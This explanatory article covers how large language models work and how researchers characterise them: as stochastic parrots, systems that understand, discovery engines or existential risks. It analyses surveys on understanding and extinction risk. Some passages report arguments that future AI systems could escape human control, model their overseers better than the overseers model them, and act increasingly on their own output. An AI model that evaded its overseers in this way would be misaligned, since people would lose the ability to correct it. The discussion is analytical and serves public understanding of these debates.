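# How researchers characterise large language models: understanding, stochastic pattern production or existential threat

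## What a language model does, and four accounts of it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers then train most models further to answer questions and carry out tasks. LLMs are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and of programs that write software or search the scientific literature. Researchers largely agree about how these models are built but disagree about how to describe the result. Some say the models understand language. Others say they recombine pieces of text without access to meaning, which readers supply. Some care less about a model's inner state than about its use as a source of ideas that people can check. Others see the start of a technology that could end human control over the future, or human life.

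### From text to probabilities

A neural network works on numbers, so a program first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a numeric identifier. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The tokenizer splits words by how often character sequences occur rather than by grammar, so it doesn't keep "happiness" whole.

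The model turns each identifier into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In these layers, an operation called attention lets the vector for one token take in information from the tokens before it. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the passage.

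After its last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score as a candidate for the next position. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. Suppose there are only three candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then draws one token at random with those probabilities, so even the lowest-scoring candidate is chosen about one time in eleven.

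Whoever runs the model can change the probabilities by setting the temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax. At temperature 0.5 the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 the probabilities are more even, at about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. They can also make the model always choose the most probable token instead of sampling at random. Either way, the model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, several hundred times for a reply of a few paragraphs.

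The model does not look up whether a statement is true at this step. Truth affects the output only to the extent that training has made true continuations more probable than false ones. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, also warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with any one sample from it. A single bad or brilliant answer is one sample drawn under particular settings, and another might have been much better or worse.

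### How training sets the probabilities

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. In the example above, the penalty is 0.41 if the text continued with the high-probability token and 2.41 if it continued with the low-probability one. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. One of the main disputes is over what a network has to learn to predict well.

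A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with a list of further questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it on examples of instructions with good responses (instruction tuning), and then on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they prefer.

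A further stage uses tasks with answers that a program can check. The model produces many attempts at a mathematics or coding problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training raises the probability of the token sequences that led to right answers. This is one way to produce what Keller and Eisenmann call reasoning LLMs, which write long intermediate text before the reply. Since that text goes back into the input, later steps can build on earlier ones.

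These stages have different targets: likely text, text that raters like, and answers that pass a check. None of these is truth in general, since raters can prefer a confident falsehood and a checker covers only the answers it can verify. The later training also makes "it just predicts the next word" a less informative description than it was for a purely pretrained model. The model still draws each token from a probability distribution, but those probabilities no longer estimate how a page of web text would continue. The later training is more than superficial because, as Lin stresses, instruction tuning and RLHF rewrite the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

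### The model and the system around it

Modern systems connect a language model to web search, calculators, code execution and answer-checking programs, and feed the results back into its input. Much of the dispute about what "the model" can do depends on whether these tools count as part of it.

Retrieved documents and external tools can make a large difference to an LLM's accuracy. Lin cites FreshQA, a test of questions about current facts, on which adding retrieved documents to the input raised the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by between 32.6% and 49.0%. GeneGPT, a system that connected an LLM to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test where LLMs without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The FreshQA result isolates the effect better because it compares the same model with and without the documents. Researchers can therefore reach opposite but correct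 findings, depending on whether they test the model alone or a product that includes these additions.

An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions such as booking a flight or deleting a file, as well as write text. The model still predicts tokens on every call. The surrounding software treats some of the output as a command, such as a database query, carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again.

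Memory is also split between the model and its surroundings. The weights, which stay fixed while people use the model, hold what Lin describes as a lossy, biased compression of the training data. The input, or context, holds the current conversation and any documents the software has added. Logs, user profiles and document stores lie outside the model, and the software copies parts of them into the context as needed.

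Sometimes a single behaviour comes from both the model and the software around it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 avoids some political subjects partly because of its training and partly because filters in the official app interrupt or overwrite its answers. The developer published the weights, so other groups could retrain the model to answer the suppressed questions without losing its reasoning ability. Users of the app had no way to tell which part of a refusal came from the training and which from the filters.

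### Four accounts

The linguist Emily Bender is the best-known proponent of the stochastic-parrot account ("stochastic" means governed by chance). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Bender and her colleagues argue that language pairs form with meaning, and that the training data contain only form. People communicate by working out one another's beliefs and intentions, and they cannot help doing the same with machine text, so they read coherence into it. This argument was part of a wider critique of bias, undocumented data and environmental cost, and Bender has since revisited what "stochastic parrot" was meant to cover. Some people in the industry respond that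 humans are parrots too. Bender replies in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people reuse phrases because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, takes the opposite view. He firmly believes that LLMs understand, as Buntz (2024) reported in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*. Hinton argues that in learning to predict words, a model develops a way of representing what they mean, although nobody put that knowledge in. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a more guarded version of this view. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and look for it inside the network in three forms: one internal representation that unites many descriptions of the same thing, links between representations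 that record facts and follow changes in the world, and compact rules that replace memorised cases. They add that much cruder mechanisms continue to operate alongside these. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, four scholars at the University of California San Diego, argue from behaviour instead. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, which Johnson reported on for the university, they conclude that LLMs have general intelligence by the standards people apply to one another. This claim is related but different, since a critic could accept that LLMs perform this well and still deny that they understand.

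The discovery-engine account is a family of views, with no founding text or single leader, on which an LLM is best seen as a generator of candidate ideas whose worth is settled by checking. Lin states it compactly in discussing FunSearch, a system that pairs an LLM with an evaluator to find new mathematical constructions. The LLM proposes candidates, the evaluator scores them, and the search continues from those that scored well. Lin argues that novelty in such cases comes from the search under an explicit evaluator, not from the model alone. On this account, it does no great harm if most candidates are wrong, provided the wrong ones are easy to reject. Lin adds that the method is strong where explicit criteria exist and weaker where people disagree about what a good answer would be.

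Hinton is also a leading proponent of the existential-risk account, on which LLMs, or the systems they lead to, could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. He left Google in 2023 and began to warn of the danger. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, reports that Hinton still has some hope, provided people take the prospect of catastrophe seriously. Wright himself argues that developers set up a training process and find out afterwards what it has produced, and that abilities nobody designed have repeatedly appeared. If people cannot see well into the network, they cannot predict its behaviour well, and a system that models human minds closely enough could come to understand its overseers better than they understand it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued, however, that researchers understand their models well enough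 for humanity not to fear large, harmful surprises.

Many researchers fit none of these accounts exactly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Yildirim and Paul, who credit LLMs with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections good enough for useful prediction but without a person's grounded concepts, which connect words to the things they are about. Lin grants the models functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not the embodied, experienced kind. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) accepts that models are not bound to truth, but rejects the parrot comparison for reasoning models because they gain information from their own earlier output, which parrots do not.

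### One invented citation, described four ways

A lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents that support a client's claim. The chatbot replies with a case, giving two plausible parties, a court, a year and a page reference. The lawyer cites it in a brief, but the case does not exist. The best-known real example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a suit in a New York federal court. Lin notes that courts responded with orders on disclosure and certification, some of which regulate "AI use" in general and don't address the specific danger of invented sources.

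Researchers agree on how a language model produces a legal citation. Citations have a rigid format and the training data contain many of them, so at each step the model gives high probability to text that fits the format. For a famous case, training may have made the exact name and numbers the most probable continuation. For an obscure point of law, the probability is spread over many plausible names and numbers, and the program still picks one. The weights are a compressed form of the training data rather than an index to it, so the program does not run a search that could return no results. If the software first retrieves real judgments and places them in the context, the model can copy a reference from them, though it might still pick a case that does not support the claim.

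On the stochastic-parrot account, the model produced the fake citation in the same way it produces citations that happen to be real. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, compares LLMs to the models economists use to forecast the next value in a series from the previous ones. Such a model can produce values nobody has observed, but they will still lie close to the fitted line. An LLM likewise produces something that "reads like a citation", a projection of what the passage ought to look like, and the lawyer took it to refer to a case. Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, recommends that sceptical users ask, among other questions, whether the input contains enough information to produce an accurate output, which it did not in this case. Bender, Gebru and colleagues point out that people read fluent text as coming from someone with "accountability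 for what is said". The model has no such accountability, so responsibility falls on the lawyer who signed the brief, and also on the company if it offered a text generator as a source of legal information.

A proponent of the understanding account would call this an error of memory. Hinton says that hallucinations are better called confabulations and are "exactly what people do", a comparison that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*. Chen and colleagues make the related point that false memories do not disqualify people from being intelligent. In Beckmann and Queloz's framework, the model could have used fairly deep machinery for the legal argument and shallow pattern completion for the page number, in the same paragraph and the same confident tone. None of this moves the blame to the software. A partner who files something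 a junior colleague misremembered, without checking it, is still at fault, and software, unlike the colleague, cannot be disciplined. When Air Canada suggested that its chatbot might itself be responsible for misinformation it gave a customer, the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* rejected the idea and held the airline liable.

On the discovery-engine account, the chatbot produced a candidate case and nobody tested it. That omission is hard to excuse, because it is easy to check whether a case exists. The account has less to offer on whether a real case supports the argument, which takes a lawyer's judgment. Responsibility lies with whoever left out the check, first the lawyer and then the firm that built a legal product without connecting it to a case database.

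Someone worried about existential risk would see the incident as small and correctable, but two of its features would matter more with a stronger system. The developers did not want this output and could not reliably prevent it, and a professional relied on it without checking it. If thousands of agents drafted and filed briefs every day, fewer people would be in a position to catch an error before it did harm. The lawyer is still responsible for this brief, but proponents of this view would put more of the responsibility on developers and governments, because no penalty imposed afterwards could undo a permanent loss of control.

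The lawyer is still responsible under all four accounts. They differ over who else is responsible and what would prevent similar cases: plainer labelling of what the product is, a better model, a database lookup, or limits on what developers build and hand over to machines.

### The accounts side by side

"Hallucination" in the table means a plausible but false or unsupported statement from a model, though the word is disputed. A "world model" is a system's internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged, which it uses to produce its output.

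| Account | What the model does | What a hallucination is | What the human contributes | Who interprets | What finding would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic parrot | Joins linguistic forms by their probabilities, without reference to meaning | Ordinary output that happens to be false | The training text, the meaning, and accountability for what the text asserts | The reader alone | A world model, learned from text, that drives the output |
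| Understanding | Forms and uses representations of what words are about | An error of memory or inference, comparable to human confabulation | Questions, correction, and responsibility for how people use the answers | The model and the reader, perhaps in different ways | Success that vanishes when the wording of a task changes and its meaning does not |
| Discovery engine | Generates candidate ideas | A failed candidate, harmful only if nobody checks it | The problem, the test, and the judgment of what is worth having | The checker, then the experts who work out what a result means | Candidates no better than those of a simple search with the same checker |
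| Existential risk | Gains abilities that its developers neither designed nor can fully predict | A sign of imperfect control, minor in itself | Oversight and limits, for as long as people can enforce them | People for now; agents increasingly act on their own output | Reliable methods to predict, inspect and correct systems as they grow more capable |

The last column simplifies the debate. People who think communication between persons is part of meaning will not give up the parrot account because of a measurement inside a network, and the good behaviour of present systems will not reassure those who expect the danger to come from future ones.

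### Why a person can hold more than one

The accounts answer partly different questions. A system without understanding could still find a proof, because a proof's validity does not depend on what produced it. Such a system could also be dangerous, because an agent with access to a power grid and a badly chosen goal can do damage whether or not it understands what a grid is. Conversely, a system that understood a great deal might be harmless if people could reliably correct it.

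Hinton combines the understanding account with the existential-risk account, and Wright presents the two as supporting each other, since a system that understands human minds well is harder to control. The combination is common, but one can hold either account without the other. The parrot account also comes from a paper about dangers, but its concerns were text that spreads prejudice and readers who mistake that text for a person's considered words. Some critics worry that the metaphor now undermines the paper's purpose. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* suggests that the image of a parrot may weaken demands for regulation, and Lin thinks that treating LLMs as mere parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse. Both could be right about the metaphor's effect on the public even if it describes the models accurately.

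The parrot account and the understanding account conflict directly over whether a language model has any access to meaning. Bender, Gebru and colleagues deny that a language model's text is grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. These are separate claims. A network that keeps track of the positions on a game board and uses them to choose its next move would be evidence of a world model, but not of an intention to communicate.

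## What surveys of researchers find

Most of the public argument about LLMs comes from a few well-known people, so it is a poor guide to how many researchers hold each view. Surveys are a better guide, though their results depend heavily on who was surveyed and how the questions were worded. They mainly cover whether language models understand or are intelligent, and how serious the existential risk from AI is.

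### Understanding and intelligence

In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Of the respondents, 51% agreed that a generative model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

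Michael and colleagues based that 51% on the 327 respondents, out of 480, who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. They left out anyone who didn't take a side. By their count, 6,323 researchers met the publication requirement, so they heard from about 5% of them. Americans were also overrepresented, at 58% of respondents against 35% of the members of the field's professional association. Since 61% of respondents in the United States agreed with the claim and only 31% of those in Europe did, a sample with fewer Americans could well have produced a majority against.

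The claim is also weaker than it sounds. It concerns what some model could do, so a person who regarded every model of 2022 as a stochastic parrot could still agree with it. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought the community should, so two respondents with the same view of the models could give opposite answers. Agreement rose to 67% when the model could also learn from images or from sensors and movement. Some of the field therefore seems to doubt that a model can learn to understand language from text alone, rather than that a machine can understand it at all.

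For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the 303 who completed the questionnaire, 29% agreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent, and about 40% agreed that future systems based on similar technology would be. Chen and colleagues, who argue in *Nature* that LLMs already have general intelligence, would have been in the minority. Højer and colleagues distributed the survey through mailing lists and social media, so the response rate is unknown.

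They also gave respondents a list of criteria and asked which ones belong to intelligence and which ones current systems lack.

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current LLM systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
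| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

More than half of the respondents found current systems lacking in each of the three criteria they most often associated with intelligence, which partly explains the 29%. The right-hand column should be read with care because respondents ticked a box for each thing they thought was missing, and an empty box could mean that they were unsure. For example, only 53% ticked embodiment, although a chatbot has no body. About a third ticked understanding as lacking, which Højer and colleagues interpret as a change from the even split in 2022. The evidence for a change is weak, since the two surveys had different respondents and different questions, and many of the other two thirds may have had no firm view.

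Opinions also varied with research goals. Only 16.2% of respondents listed creating intelligent technology as a goal, and they were more likely than the rest to call current systems intelligent. The association is modest, at 0.21 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Those who study how technology and society affect each other were more likely to disagree strongly that current systems are intelligent. The data don't show whether people choose to build intelligent machines because they think it feasible, or come to think it feasible because they have committed their careers to it. Opinions also differed by seniority, with about 56% of students calling the systems intelligent and 77% of senior researchers saying they were not.

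### How likely researchers think extinction is

In the 2022 NLP survey, 36% of those who took a side agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that they would have agreed with milder wording. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose their training data, design and use.

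The best-known figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the Berkeley research organisation AI Impacts. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They emailed everyone whose address they could find, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses.

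Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The first was how probable it was that future advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers. The second question was about the same outcome, but only if it resulted from human inability to control advanced AI. Its median was 10% and its mean 19.4%. The third question added a limit of 100 years to the first, and had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

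The second result is inconsistent, because the group asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher probabilities than the group asked about extinction by AI in general. The first is one way the second could happen, so it cannot be more probable. The same thing happened in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The medians are reasonable evidence that many AI researchers don't dismiss the danger, but they are too sensitive to wording to measure it.

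In a separate question, respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Most of them (68.3%) rated good outcomes as more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

### The dispute over framing

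Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading it. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most people who answer such surveys analyse the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions on extinction did not specify how it would happen.

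Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that someone should run at least one survey to find out. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she adds that people had often assumed nobody in the field was worried, and that even rough guesses are enough to disprove this.

Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the question on good and bad outcomes, but not to the three direct questions about extinction. Their wording includes no such assumption, and they produced medians at least as high, so the assumption alone does not explain the 5%. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace and colleagues supply some of the evidence for it. They cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on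 how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may answer more consistently, but a typical answer of "5%" might mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond, and note that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has made existential risk from AI one of its main causes. Grace answers that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. She also found that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

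This is good evidence that the median did not come from researchers already deeply worried about AI, but it doesn't answer the complaint about framing, because people who have hardly considered a question are probably most easily led by its wording. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out another gap in the sample. AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, where researchers might have other priorities.

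### Why "3%" and "5%" do not conflict

In mid-2024 a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open-ended question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted the 3,718 answers into categories by hand. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of them, and the problem of aligning AI with human values or keeping it under control appeared in 4.0%. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

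The 3% and AI Impacts' 5% measure different things, so the two surveys could both be right. The 3% is the share of respondents whose greatest worry was existential risk, while the 5% is the median probability that respondents gave. If every researcher thought there was a 5% chance of extinction from AI and a 95% chance that AI would ruin public debate within a few years, many of them might well name misinformation as their main worry. AI Impacts would then report a median of 5%, and the London team might find almost nobody in the existential-risk category.

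The London survey illustrates the difference. When O'Donovan and colleagues let respondents choose several harms from a list, disinformation was among the three most often chosen. When the same respondents answered an open question, fewer than one in eleven mentioned misinformation. Leaving it out of an open answer doesn't show that a respondent thought it harmless, and the same holds for existential risk.

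In the team's public summary, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers in the subtitle that the survey "suggests not", which is a stronger conclusion than this question supports. The result does show that existential risk is not at the front of most researchers' minds, which is informative given how much of the press coverage is about it. O'Donovan and colleagues take it as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase they borrow from Narayanan and Kapoor. The 3.4% is also a narrow count, because answers about alignment, human disempowerment, superintelligent systems and unspecified safety fears went into separate categories. Together the five categories come to 12% at most, and less if some answers fell into more than one.

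O'Donovan and colleagues object more generally to AI Impacts' practice of asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that this treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The first criticism is fair, and Grace and colleagues themselves warn that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting. The second is less fair, because AI Impacts published the full range of answers, which was very wide. Open questions also bias the results, towards harms already in the news and away from unlikely events that would be far worse.

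Respondents divide more clearly over the future of the technology. Just over half of the London sample (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, though respondents interpreted the term for themselves. About 5% of those who agreed were most worried about existential risk or alignment, against 1% of those who did not believe in AGI. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Researchers who believe in AGI may still doubt that today's methods will produce it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. They also cite Bao and colleagues, who questioned 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%, and found that the largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits.

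### Who answered

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace puts the figure for the same survey at 4%. Both are correct, because they count different people. The London team collected 43,325 AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of their authors, picked at random. Within a month, 7,595 people had started the survey (7.6% of those invited), and 5,318 of them finished it (5.3% of those invited). The team analysed only the 4,260 finished surveys from people who had ticked the consent form (4.3% of those invited).

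AI Impacts' 15% likewise includes some people who didn't finish, and it leaves out addresses that bounced. Finished surveys as a share of all addresses emailed were about 13% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for the London team. AI Impacts' rate is still considerably higher, probably partly because it offered $50 and the London team offered nothing. Grace also complains that outsiders could not inspect how the London team chose its population, but this hardly fits the procedure the team describes in the 2026 paper.

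A low response rate biases a survey's results only if non-respondents think differently from respondents. AI Impacts looked up what it could about non-respondents and found that women had responded at about two thirds of the overall rate. The women who responded expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Because women made up only about a tenth of the population surveyed, the effect on the totals was small. This kind of check would miss differences of opinion that do not follow sex, region or type of employer.

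### Open letters and the speed of development

Researchers also express their views by signing statements. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

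A letter like this has no response rate, because nobody counts the employees who read it and decided not to sign. A signature also reveals little about a person's reasons. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. Laura Weidinger's reason was that if AI really will be as transformative as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague, and vague wording makes it easier for people with different beliefs to sign the same text. The letter asks for the means to slow down, so signing it does not necessarily mean supporting a slowdown now.

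The letter shows that more than a thousand people inside the industry, some of them very senior, were willing to put their names to a warning about their own employers' work, which an anonymous survey can't show. But treating the signatories as a sample of the whole field is misleading. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) begins "Experts agree", but agreement is guaranteed among people who have chosen to sign a condemnation.

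Surveys on the same subject have found much less agreement. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. Some 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted during three years of rapid progress, but the two figures show this only if the surveys asked similar people similar questions. Asking which rate of progress would make people most optimistic is different from asking whether development should slow down or stop.

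### What surveys can settle, and for how long

Surveys can correct researchers' mistaken ideas of what their colleagues think. In 2022 Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess one another's answers. On average they expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. The minority who held this view had evidently been vocal enough to seem larger than it was. The London team makes a similar complaint about AI in general. In a passage quoted by Tech Brew (2025), they describe a wide range of views "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

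A majority can still be wrong, and survey answers sometimes contradict each other. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another when machines would be able to perform every occupation. The combined forecasts put the chance at 50% by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why the two dates would be 69 years apart.

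The answers also date from different stages of the technology.

| Survey | When people answered | Population | Answers analysed | Response rate | Models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | Authors of at least two recent NLP papers | 327 | About 5% of those eligible | Before ChatGPT |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% | Seven months after GPT-4 |
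| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 7.6% started, 4.3% analysed | Before OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| Højer and colleagues | November 2024–January 2025 | Researchers reached through mailing lists and social media | 303 | Unknown | Soon after that model |

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and Grace's FAQ describes the results as coming soon.

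Answers to some survey questions go out of date faster than others. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. It had moved by only one year in the six years before 2022. The median probabilities of extinction did not change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Judgments about what "current systems" lack probably go out of date fastest, because those systems are replaced within months. Højer and colleagues' respondents, for example, were describing the chatbots of late 2024.

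## Arguments about whether text alone can give understanding

The NLP researchers split almost evenly in 2022 over whether a text-only model could understand language, but they had no definition of "understand" to work from. The linguists and philosophers who argue about the question define the word in different ways, which accounts for much of their disagreement.

### Meaning as a link to something outside language

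The best-known argument that text alone is not enough for understanding comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, specifically a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a real window, and a listener who understands knows which window the speaker means.

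Listeners guess what a speaker has in mind by combining conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same wherever people use it, with what they know about the situation. Bender and Koller borrow an example from Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon for the camera". The listener has to work out that "a Napoleon" is a pose with one hand inside the coat.

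They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. Strings are form, so the training data contain only the first half of each pair. They argue that the system cannot learn how expressions connect to what those expressions are about, because nothing in the data makes that connection. They intend this as a point of principle that holds however much text the system is trained on.

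The last step is the most open to doubt. Scientists often learn about things absent from their data, as astronomers do when they work out what a star is made of from its light. Text is also an indirect effect of the world, because people write about things they have seen and done. Bender and Koller accept that text is a projection of speakers' intents, but they call it "hopeless" to reconstruct those intents from text without some way of testing guesses about them. They could add that astronomers knew what light to expect because they had heated the same elements in a laboratory.

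### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an underwater telegraph cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't visit the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

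O handles small talk well, because chat about daily life only has to be coherent. Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks what B thinks. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and cannot build anything. It has noticed that B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, since she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has nothing useful to send, and A would discover the deception at this point if she survived.

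Bender and Koller use the story to argue that O does not know what its words mean and that its replies will eventually reveal this. John Searle had made only the first claim in his 1980 Chinese room argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces flawless Chinese answers by following rules in a library of books. Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", so the behaviour of later models bears on their argument.

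When they typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice in response to the same plea. Johnson reports that by March 2025, judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, far more often than they chose the actual humans. A defender of the octopus test can reply that the web is full of advice about bears, that a chat is not a very sensitive test, and that OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 on images and human ratings as well as text. These are fair replies, but a machine can now answer A's plea, contrary to the story's ending, so the dispute returns to whether the machine knows what a bear is.

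Two further thought experiments isolate the problem of learning meaning. In one, someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or sample inputs and outputs, and then asks it to run a program. In the other, someone trains a model on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller deliberately propose tests that they call ridiculous. The tests are unfair because the training leaves out what a system would need to pass them.

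Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a system could learn what Java means from these tests, but only if its developer equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Developers don't build such a component into LLMs, yet LLMs predict the output of short programs quite well. This suggests that ordinary text contains more partial links to other things than the phrase "only form" implies, though the evidence is not conclusive because developers now also train models on the results of running code.

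Bender and Koller argue that O could not keep up the pretence for ever, however many messages it read, because people constantly form new intents and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This conclusion follows only if memorising is the sole alternative to grasping meaning. An octopus that had worked out general rules, or built an internal map of the islands from what A and B typed, would not need an infinite list.

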